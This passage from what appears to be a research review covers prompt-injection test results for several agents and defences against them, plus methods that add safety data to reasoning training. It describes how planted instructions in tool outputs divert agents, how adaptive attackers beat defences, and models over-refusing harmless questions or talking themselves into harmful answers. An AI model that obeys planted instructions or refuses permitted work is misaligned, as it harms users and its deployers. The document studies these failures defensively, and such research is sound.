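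Without any added defence, Ultra carried out 51 of the 105 indirect attacks, or 48.6%, and 70.5% of the direct ones. The table compares these rates with those of the five other models, also undefended.

| Model | Indirect attacks | Direct attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% | 1.9% |
| GLM-5 | 33.3% | 45.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 39.0% | 71.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 48.6% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 61.0% | 54.3% |
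| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 61.0% | 81.0% |

Ultra had the third-highest rate of the six on both kinds of attack. With 105 attacks, its true rate on indirect attacks could plausibly be from 39% to 58%, so the test does not clearly separate it from Kimi-K2.5. Ultra was clearly much easier to divert than Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed Anthropic model.

Ultra achieved 70.5% of harmful goals in the direct attacks, where a user asked for them, so its ability $c$ is at least about 0.7 if the indirect goals are equally difficult. It may be higher, because Ultra may have refused some direct requests that it was able to carry out. By this estimate, Ultra tried to follow between 49% and 69% of the planted instructions. Counting only completed attacks may therefore miss some of Ultra's susceptibility, but probably not most of it.

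Four of the nine researchers, including one with a joint university post, list NVIDIA as an affiliation, so the test is not fully independent. The researchers were also presenting a defence, which looks more useful when undefended models do badly. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the sessions, so the scores may include judging errors that AgentDojo's fixed programs would avoid.

Li, Ma and colleagues had no version of Ultra without NVIDIA's injection training, so their result does not show that the training failed. Without that training, an otherwise identical model might have followed 80% of the indirect attacks, in which case the training prevented about two fifths of those, or it might have followed the same 49%, in which case the training did nothing on this test. NVIDIA could distinguish these cases by running the same test on the unreleased checkpoint from just before distillation. A better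 comparison would repeat the distillation without the safety teacher, since the other teachers may also have affected how Ultra handles planted text.

The training could also have worked only on attacks like those in its data. NVIDIA always planted the instruction in the result of a reading tool and tried to make the model call a separate writing tool. DecodingTrust-Agent also plants instructions in tool descriptions, and some of its attacks change the inputs to a call the user requested. Scoring each type of attack separately would show whether Ultra had learned to ignore injected instructions in general or only to avoid unexpected tools.

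Models that better resisted direct attacks did not always better resist indirect ones. Kimi-K2.5 carried out more direct attacks than Qwen3.7-plus but fewer indirect ones. One would expect this if recognising a harmful request and recognising who gave an instruction are partly separate skills. NVIDIA describes a specialist teacher for planted instructions but none for refusing users' harmful requests, and Ultra did worse on the direct attacks than on the indirect ones. That comparison is only suggestive, because the direct and indirect tasks may differ in difficulty.

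The table also can't show whether learning to reason makes agents easier to divert, because it doesn't pair any model with a version that lacks that training. The closest matched evidence is still the comparison of reasoning modes by Jia and colleagues, in which a reasoning trace helped some models and harmed others. Krishna and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, but only on attacks that came from the user.

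### Training a model to rank its instructions

NVIDIA's teacher learns from examples of particular attacks. A more general approach, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024 as the "instruction hierarchy", is to train a model to prioritize instructions by their source. The deployer's system prompt takes priority over the user's message, and both take priority over text that a tool returns. When two instructions conflict, training rewards the model for following the one with higher priority. The model is therefore trained to reject a conflicting instruction planted in a tool's output because of where it appears, even if it mentions nothing dangerous.

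SecAlign, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses preference training to teach a model to follow the user's request and ignore instructions planted in data. Each training example contains a request and data with a planted instruction. The chosen response answers the user, and the rejected response obeys the planted instruction. Training with DPO makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Meta SecAlign applies the method to open-weight Llama models.

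Unlike NVIDIA's rule, SecAlign's pairs compare whole responses, so a developer could pair an honest candidate assessment with one that obeys the hidden text in the résumé, even though neither contains a tool call. But a person or another model has to write suitable pairs, whereas NVIDIA's rule can score any session automatically.

Both approaches risk teaching the model to ignore too much. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the agent has to take the payment details from that file. If a user asks an agent to work through a to-do list, the agent should follow the instructions in the list but still ignore any that someone else has added for another purpose. A test of such training therefore needs to include harmless tasks like these, or it will miss cases where the model ignores text it should use.

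CaMeL, a defence that works through software around the model, can block attacks but greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. It separates the agent's plan from untrusted data and restricts what the data can influence. In tests by Li, Ma and colleagues, it reduced the average attack success rate of the three models on AgentDojo from 27.4% to zero, but the share of user tasks they completed fell from 71.5% to 41.0%. On AgentDyn, where harmless third-party text can contain instructions that are relevant to the task, the models completed 73.3% of the tasks without CaMeL and none with it. Li, Ma and colleagues adapted CaMeL to these tests themselves and were comparing it with their own system, so its designers might have got better results. CaMeL also involves no training, so a model trained with SecAlign would not necessarily have the same drop in completed tasks.

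Such software can block a tool call whatever the model decides. Training, as Li, Ma and colleagues point out, only makes a model more likely to behave well. If a trained agent still follows one planted instruction in a hundred, an attacker who can send it thousands of emails may eventually succeed.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of the rates above come from attacks written before the test began, but a real attacker can try again with different wording. If a model resists 95% of single attempts, at least one of 16 independent attempts would succeed 56% of the time. Real attempts are not independent. A model that ignores one version may well ignore similar ones, which lowers the figure, but an attacker who learns from each failure can raise it. Debenedetti and colleagues account for repeated attempts with an optional score that counts a pair as broken if any attack in a collection succeeds.

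They also warn that a defence can easily stop particular known attacks without being robust, and they designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add attacks aimed at each new defence. Zhan and colleagues supported this warning in 2025 by showing that adaptive attacks could break defences against indirect injection. Li, Ma and colleagues cite that work in writing that such attacks defeat most published defences. A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that training such as SecAlign would withstand a determined attacker.

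Li, Ma and colleagues tested their own defensive software around GLM-5.2, using DeepSeek V4-Flash as an attacker that revised each injection after seeing the agent's response. The attacker succeeded on 10.7% of tasks with the original injections. After eight revisions it had succeeded at least once on 17.9%, and the figure was the same after sixteen. They consider this robust. But all the reported rates are multiples of 1/28, which suggests that the test had only about 28 tasks and that the rise was from three successes to five. A stronger model or a skilled person might have succeeded on more tasks.

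The loop NVIDIA used to create its training data already includes an attacker of this kind. NVIDIA could test Ultra's resistance to attacks adapted to it by running that loop against Ultra instead of Nano and reporting how many attempts an attack needs to succeed, both before and after the safety teacher's training.

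## Adding safety data to reasoning training

If reasoning training has weakened a model's refusals, developers can mix safety examples into that training or add safety training afterwards. Both methods have sharply reduced compliance with harmful requests in small open models. The side effects vary widely and can include worse reasoning, refusals of harmless requests, or both.

### Fifty safety examples

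After finding that s1.1-7B often justified harmful requests in its reasoning, Yong and Bach retrained the model with some safety data. They started again from the Qwen assistant and used the same 1,000 worked examples, plus a random sample from STAR-1, a public set of 1,000 safety examples. The reasoning trace in a STAR-1 example classifies the user's request, states a relevant rule from an AI company's usage policy, and checks whether the request breaks it.

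Fifty of these examples were enough to reduce harmful compliance on direct requests from 80.2% to 4.9%, close to the rate of the original Qwen assistant. Scores in mathematics and science did not fall. Yong and Bach repeated the experiment with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows harmful compliance rates with and without the 50 examples.

| Requests | Qwen, without | Qwen, with | Llama, without | Llama, with |
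|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 80.2% | 4.9% | 81.7% | 8.1% |
| Three common attacks (range) | 85.4–92.1% | 14.3–16.8% | 87.2–93.8% | 14.4–17.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 19.7% | 94.1% | 24.6% |

The repair is weaker against attacks, probably because the 50 examples contain only undisguised requests. More examples of the same kind would not help much. With all 1,000 STAR-1 examples, the Llama rate on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised requests, was still 21.4%. RECAP, which trains models with flawed reasoning traces, lowered it to 11.3%.

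Yong and Bach did not measure over-refusal. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained seven other models on the full STAR-1 set and tested them on XSTest, whose harmless questions sound dangerous. DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B refused 0.4% of these questions before the training and 12.0% after it, and the smallest Qwen3 model went from 5.2% to 22.4%. Training on fifty examples might increase refusals less, but the repair can't be called complete without testing for over-refusal.

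The repaired Qwen model's traces also still contained excuses for harmful requests. Yong and Bach found this self-jailbreaking in about 37% of its safe responses. The excuses no longer led to a harmful answer because the model had become less inclined to comply. The rates above cover only final answers, so they do not show whether the traces contain dangerous detail.

It is unclear how many safety examples a full-sized recipe would need. They made up nearly 5% of Yong and Bach's training data, about 50 times their share in Llama-Nemotron, but NVIDIA used over 600 times as many. Yong and Bach always used the same 1,000 reasoning examples, so their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the number of safety examples from the effect of their share.

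### The safety tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found that safety training could badly damage reasoning. They took finished reasoning models and trained them for five passes on 1,000 safety examples. *SAVeR²* (2026) gives a definition of the cost that amounts to

$$\text{safety tax} = \max\big(0,\ J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\big)$$

where $J$ is the model's reasoning score, $\theta_0$ its parameters before safety training and $\theta$ its parameters afterwards. If reasoning improves, the tax is zero.

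Huang and colleagues compared two sets of safety examples. They built the first, DirectRefusal, in which every harmful question is followed by the same kind of short, fixed trace and then a refusal. The second is a sample of harmful questions from SafeChain, with long traces written by a DeepSeek-R1 model. The table shows the results for s1.1-32B, with the assistant it was built from in the top row.

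| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered reasoning scores by an average of 31 points, which left the model worse at reasoning than the original assistant. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered reasoning scores by an average of 7 points.

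Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. However, in their own results, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of LIMO, another reasoning model built on the same assistant, by 8 points without reducing its harmful answers, which went from 29.5% to 30.5%. Some of the lost reasoning may therefore come from the particular data set rather than from learning to refuse.

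DirectRefusal suggests how such damage could arise. All of its examples pair a question with a brief trace and a refusal, with no long solutions to harmless questions. After five passes over this data, the model may well have learned to think briefly and refuse in general. Huang and colleagues did not test over-refusal, but Lee and colleagues did when they trained other models on the same kind of data. Qwen3-0.6B then refused 83.6% of the harmless XSTest questions, and DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B refused 50.0%.

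Those models lost much less reasoning ability than s1.1-32B, though. Across the seven models Lee and colleagues tested, DirectRefusal lowered the average reasoning score by at most 4.7 points. One likely reason is that they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, whereas Huang and colleagues updated the whole model. The models and some of the tests also differ, so testing this explanation would require a direct comparison.

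### Safety traces from the model itself

Lee and colleagues suspected that borrowed traces do harm because they teach the model to reason in another model's style. In their method, ThinkSafe, the model writes its own safety examples:

1. The researchers put an instruction in front of each harmful request, telling the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse.
2. The model writes a trace and a response. It also answers harmless requests, without the added instruction.
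3. A classifier, Llama Guard 3, removes the unsafe responses.
4. The researchers remove the added instruction and train the model on the remaining examples.

The model thus learns to respond to the bare request as it did when told to refuse.

Lee and colleagues support the idea with a short calculation. For a given prompt, let $p$ be the model's own distribution of responses, $\alpha$ the share of those responses that pass the safety filter, and $p^+$ the distribution of the ones that pass. If the training responses come from some distribution $r$ and all pass the filter, then

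$$\text{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log \alpha + \text{KL}(r \,\|\, p^+)$$

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the training responses and what the model would have written without the training. If 40% of the model's responses pass, the first term on the right is 0.92, regardless of the examples' source. The second term is zero only if the examples follow the distribution of the model's own safe responses, so traces from a different model generally require a larger change.

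The added instruction weakens this argument because it changes which safe responses the model writes. Lee and colleagues prove that ThinkSafe still requires a smaller change in the model's distribution of responses than traces from another model do only if the instruction's effect is small enough. A smaller change also doesn't guarantee better reasoning.

In the most direct test, Lee and colleagues used the same method to generate safety examples with Qwen3-1.7B and with DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model, then trained each model on the other's examples. Qwen's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points, compared with 0.5 points when it was trained on its own examples. The DeepSeek model also reasoned worse when trained on Qwen's examples. Since the two models are similar in size, the problem is not just that a large teacher's traces are too difficult for a small student.

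### How ThinkSafe compares with borrowed data

The table compares ThinkSafe with three other sets of safety data on two of the seven models. StrongReject contains plainly harmful requests. The reasoning score is the average across four mathematics and science tests, and all figures are percentages.

| Model and safety data | StrongReject, harmful | WildJailbreak, harmful | XSTest, refused | Reasoning |
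|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none added | 4.5 | 38.4 | 0.4 | 76.1 |
| DirectRefusal | 1.9 | 28.1 | 37.6 | 78.0 |
| SafeChain | 39.0 | 36.4 | 1.2 | 78.7 |
| STAR-1 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 6.8 | 78.6 |
| ThinkSafe | 0.3 | 7.4 | 1.2 | 78.4 |
| Distilled Llama 8B, none added | 54.0 | 49.7 | 0.4 | 67.7 |
| DirectRefusal | 0.6 | 32.6 | 50.0 | 62.9 |
| SafeChain | 46.3 | 42.5 | 1.6 | 64.1 |
| STAR-1 | 3.5 | 17.6 | 12.0 | 64.5 |
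| ThinkSafe | 26.5 | 21.2 | 1.6 | 67.6 |

On Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe gave the lowest rates of harmful answers with almost no over-refusal. On the distilled Llama, it preserved nearly all of the model's reasoning ability, but the model still gave harmful answers to about a quarter of the plainly harmful requests, compared with 3.5% after STAR-1. ThinkSafe relies on the model's existing ability to refuse, which Lee and colleagues warn that a model without earlier safety training may lack. The distilled Llama may be such a model, since DeepSeek built it from a pre-trained model, not from Meta's assistant.

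ThinkSafe preserved reasoning better than any of the data sets with borrowed traces in five of the seven models. In Qwen3-8B, one of the exceptions, all the data sets raised the reasoning score by about the same amount. Even DirectRefusal, which contains no science, raised the model's GPQA score from 50.7% to 59.4%. The gain probably came from something other than new scientific knowledge, perhaps from the model finishing its answers in the expected format more often.

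Safety data generated by another model can also make a model less safe. Training on SafeChain raised Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful answers on StrongReject from 4.5% to 39.0%, and the rate also rose in the three smaller Qwen3 models. The Qwen models may have learned DeepSeek-R1's weaker safety standards from the traces it generated for SafeChain. STAR-1's traces also come from a larger model, but that model applied written policies, and the dataset includes only the best 1,000 examples. Training on STAR-1 made Qwen3-8B safer.

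The evaluation favours ThinkSafe because Llama Guard 3 both chose its training examples and judged which answers were harmful. The training could therefore have taught the models to satisfy that particular classifier. Repeating the evaluation with a different judge would settle this. Lee and colleagues tested only models of up to eight billion parameters, with single questions and no tools.

### What determines the cost

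Several differences between the experiments could explain why Huang and colleagues found a large tax and later researchers found a small one. Huang and colleagues updated all the parameters and included no ordinary problems among their safety examples to keep the model in practice. Yong and Bach mixed the safety examples with the reasoning examples from the start. Lee and colleagues did safety training after reasoning training, as Huang and colleagues had, but they used LoRA and added harmless requests that the model answered in its usual way. Safety training can therefore come last without a large tax, though none of these experiments varied only the order.

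Removing the reasoning traces from refusals can also hurt the trained model. When Lee and colleagues deleted the reasoning from ThinkSafe's refusals but kept it in the answers to harmless requests, the distilled Llama scored about 3 points lower on reasoning. Its safety average, which combines three rates of harmful answers with over-refusal, worsened from 19.1% to 33.7%. Qwen3-0.6B scored 2 points lower on reasoning, but its safety average improved slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0%. NVIDIA seems to have used a similar mixture for Llama-Nemotron, with traces in the solutions but not in the refusals.

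*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who got a better trade-off from shorter safety traces. It also describes RPSA, an earlier method that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning.

Reinforcement learning also avoids training on another model's reasoning traces, because the model learns from its own attempts. Lee and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on Qwen3-0.6B, along with a form of on-policy distillation that used the same model, instructed to refuse, as the teacher.

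| Method | Safety average (lower is better) | Reasoning | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 48.2 | 45.0 | – |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.1 |
| ThinkSafe with a penalty for drift | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.5 |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| On-policy distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |

GRPO and on-policy distillation slightly improved this model's reasoning rather than weakening it. The drift penalty, which keeps answers to harmless requests close to the original model's, gave ThinkSafe almost the same benefit in much less time. These results come from one very small model, but they are encouraging for Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose later training also used on-policy distillation.

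### Traces that apply a written policy

NVIDIA's recent safety data has several of the features that worked well in these experiments. For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA assembled about 45,000 examples. It took prompts from four public collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks, and added synthetic prompts designed to provoke over-refusal, demographic bias or the reproduction of copyrighted text. The data also covered more kinds of attack, including planted instructions.

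NVIDIA then assigned each prompt a response policy based on its existing safety labels and the output of small classifiers, which checked for signs such as a risk of self-harm or a hidden instruction. The policy might call for a refusal with a brief explanation, details of a helpline, or an answer to only the harmless part of the request.

For each example, a language model first wrote a short trace explaining why the request might be unsafe and what limits apply, then wrote a response based on that trace. A moderation model removed any unsafe results.

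For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA kept these examples and translated them into German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Chinese. It checked each translation by translating it back into English and dropped examples whose meaning had shifted too far, which removed 10–15% in each language. About 15,000 examples per language remained after sampling, for a total of about 135,000.

NVIDIA treats safety far more carefully here than in Llama-Nemotron, but it has not published an experiment that removes the safety data or changes its size. Ultra often complied with direct attacks in the test by Li, Ma and colleagues, which suggests that the safety examples did not carry over well to tasks with tools, though Ultra might have done even worse without them.

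NVIDIA adapted the two-step method from deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024. OpenAI also used deliberative alignment for its open-weight gpt-oss models. In the first step, a model receives a request and the relevant safety policy and writes a reasoning trace that applies the policy. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and uses the example for SFT, so the trained model learns to recall the rules itself. In the second step, reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the policy scores the model's responses. This training could help with requests unlike those in the training data, because the model can apply the rules to them.

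### The wording of a refusal

Over-refusal may come partly from the stock phrases that begin most refusals. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested this with 256 safety examples in which each response had a phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that" and an explanation of what was wrong with the request. They created different versions of the examples by moving the phrase, deleting it, or making the explanation more or less specific. They then trained copies of four pre-trained models on each version, along with 1,024 ordinary examples.

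The table shows the share of requests answered by each of two models. A higher share is better on XSTest, whose questions are harmless, and a lower share is better on MaliciousInstruct, whose requests are harmful.

| Safety responses in training | Llama, XSTest | Llama, MaliciousInstruct | Mistral, XSTest | Mistral, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then explanation | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
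| Explanation, then stock phrase | 60% | 4% | 60% | 2% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
| Explanation that names the request | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

Removing the phrase let Llama answer nearly twice as many harmless questions. Kim and Kim argue that the model otherwise learns to connect the phrase with alarming words such as "blow up", whether the user wants to blow up a house or a balloon. An explanation that names the specific request forces the model to learn what makes the request harmful.

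They describe the safety performance as comparable. That is fair for jailbreaks, where the averages differed by only a point, but removing the phrase raised harmful compliance on MaliciousInstruct by 4 to 6 points. A developer might accept that increase in exchange for far fewer false refusals.

These were not reasoning models, but the finding fits the DirectRefusal result, where training on a fixed trace and a refusal caused extreme over-refusal. A trace that considers the request before refusing puts the explanation first, like the second row of the table. This may be one reason STAR-1 and ThinkSafe caused less over-refusal than DirectRefusal.

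OpenAI took the idea further in its closed GPT-5 models in August 2025 with a method called safe-completion training. It rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within the safety policy, rather than for refusing whenever a request looks harmful. The model might explain in general terms how a type of lock works but leave out instructions for opening one. A test that counts only refusals would be misleading, because it would count a safe partial answer as a failure to refuse.

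### Teaching a model to say "I don't know" as well

A developer may also want the model to abstain when it doesn't have an answer. Abstaining and refusing both mean declining to give what the user asked for, so training one behaviour could affect the other.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained three assistants with seven to nine billion parameters to abstain when they lack knowledge and to refuse unsafe requests, teaching the two behaviours in either order. Teaching abstention first preserved general ability and factual accuracy. Teaching safety first produced high rates of safety refusal but substantially reduced ability and accuracy.

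They suggest that safety training followed by abstention training can suppress answers in general. Their choice of safety data, FalseReject, may have contributed because it was designed to reduce over-refusal. Using it last could have undone some of the unnecessary refusals from the abstention stage. With other safety data, the order might matter less.

Son and colleagues wrote 213 sets of four similar questions to test whether the two behaviours share a mechanism. A set might ask for the phone number of an invented person, which the model cannot know, and that of a real private individual, which it should not give out. Each of these questions is paired with a similar one that the model should answer. For each behaviour, they computed a direction in the model's activations by averaging the difference between the questions it should decline and their pairs.

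The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals from the activations also recognised abstentions with 80–86% accuracy. A classifier trained on abstentions recognised safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The two behaviours therefore overlap only partly, so a model such as gpt-oss-120b could refuse well and still make things up. Son and colleagues kept only questions that all their models handled correctly, so the overlap may differ in harder cases.

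NVIDIA included safety examples in Nemotron 3 Ultra's SFT and trained its abstention teacher later, which resembles the less successful order. But NVIDIA then distilled from several teachers together instead of training one behaviour after the other, so the finding about order may not apply. Testing Ultra's refusal and factual accuracy before and after distillation would show whether the two behaviours interfered with each other.

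### Further training after release

Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can train the model further, and the developer cannot withdraw or update copies already downloaded. A company that offers a closed model controls every later change to it.

Training can remove refusal unintentionally and with little computing, as it did in s1.1-7B. Huang and colleagues completed their DirectRefusal training on the much larger s1.1-32B in ten minutes on eight H200 chips. Someone could presumably reverse that training with a similar amount of computing.

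Safety data can still protect users whose model was retrained for an ordinary purpose. Yong and Bach urge developers to include safety examples when they add reasoning to open models, and including 50 takes almost no extra resources. ThinkSafe lets developers generate this data without another model's traces, provided the model they start with can already refuse harmful requests.

Neither method stops someone who wants a harmful model, because they can leave out the safety examples or train on harmful ones. Tamirisa and colleagues have worked on safeguards that are harder to remove by further training. O'Brien and colleagues instead filter dangerous material out of the pre-training data, so that a model that no longer refuses requests can provide less dangerous information.
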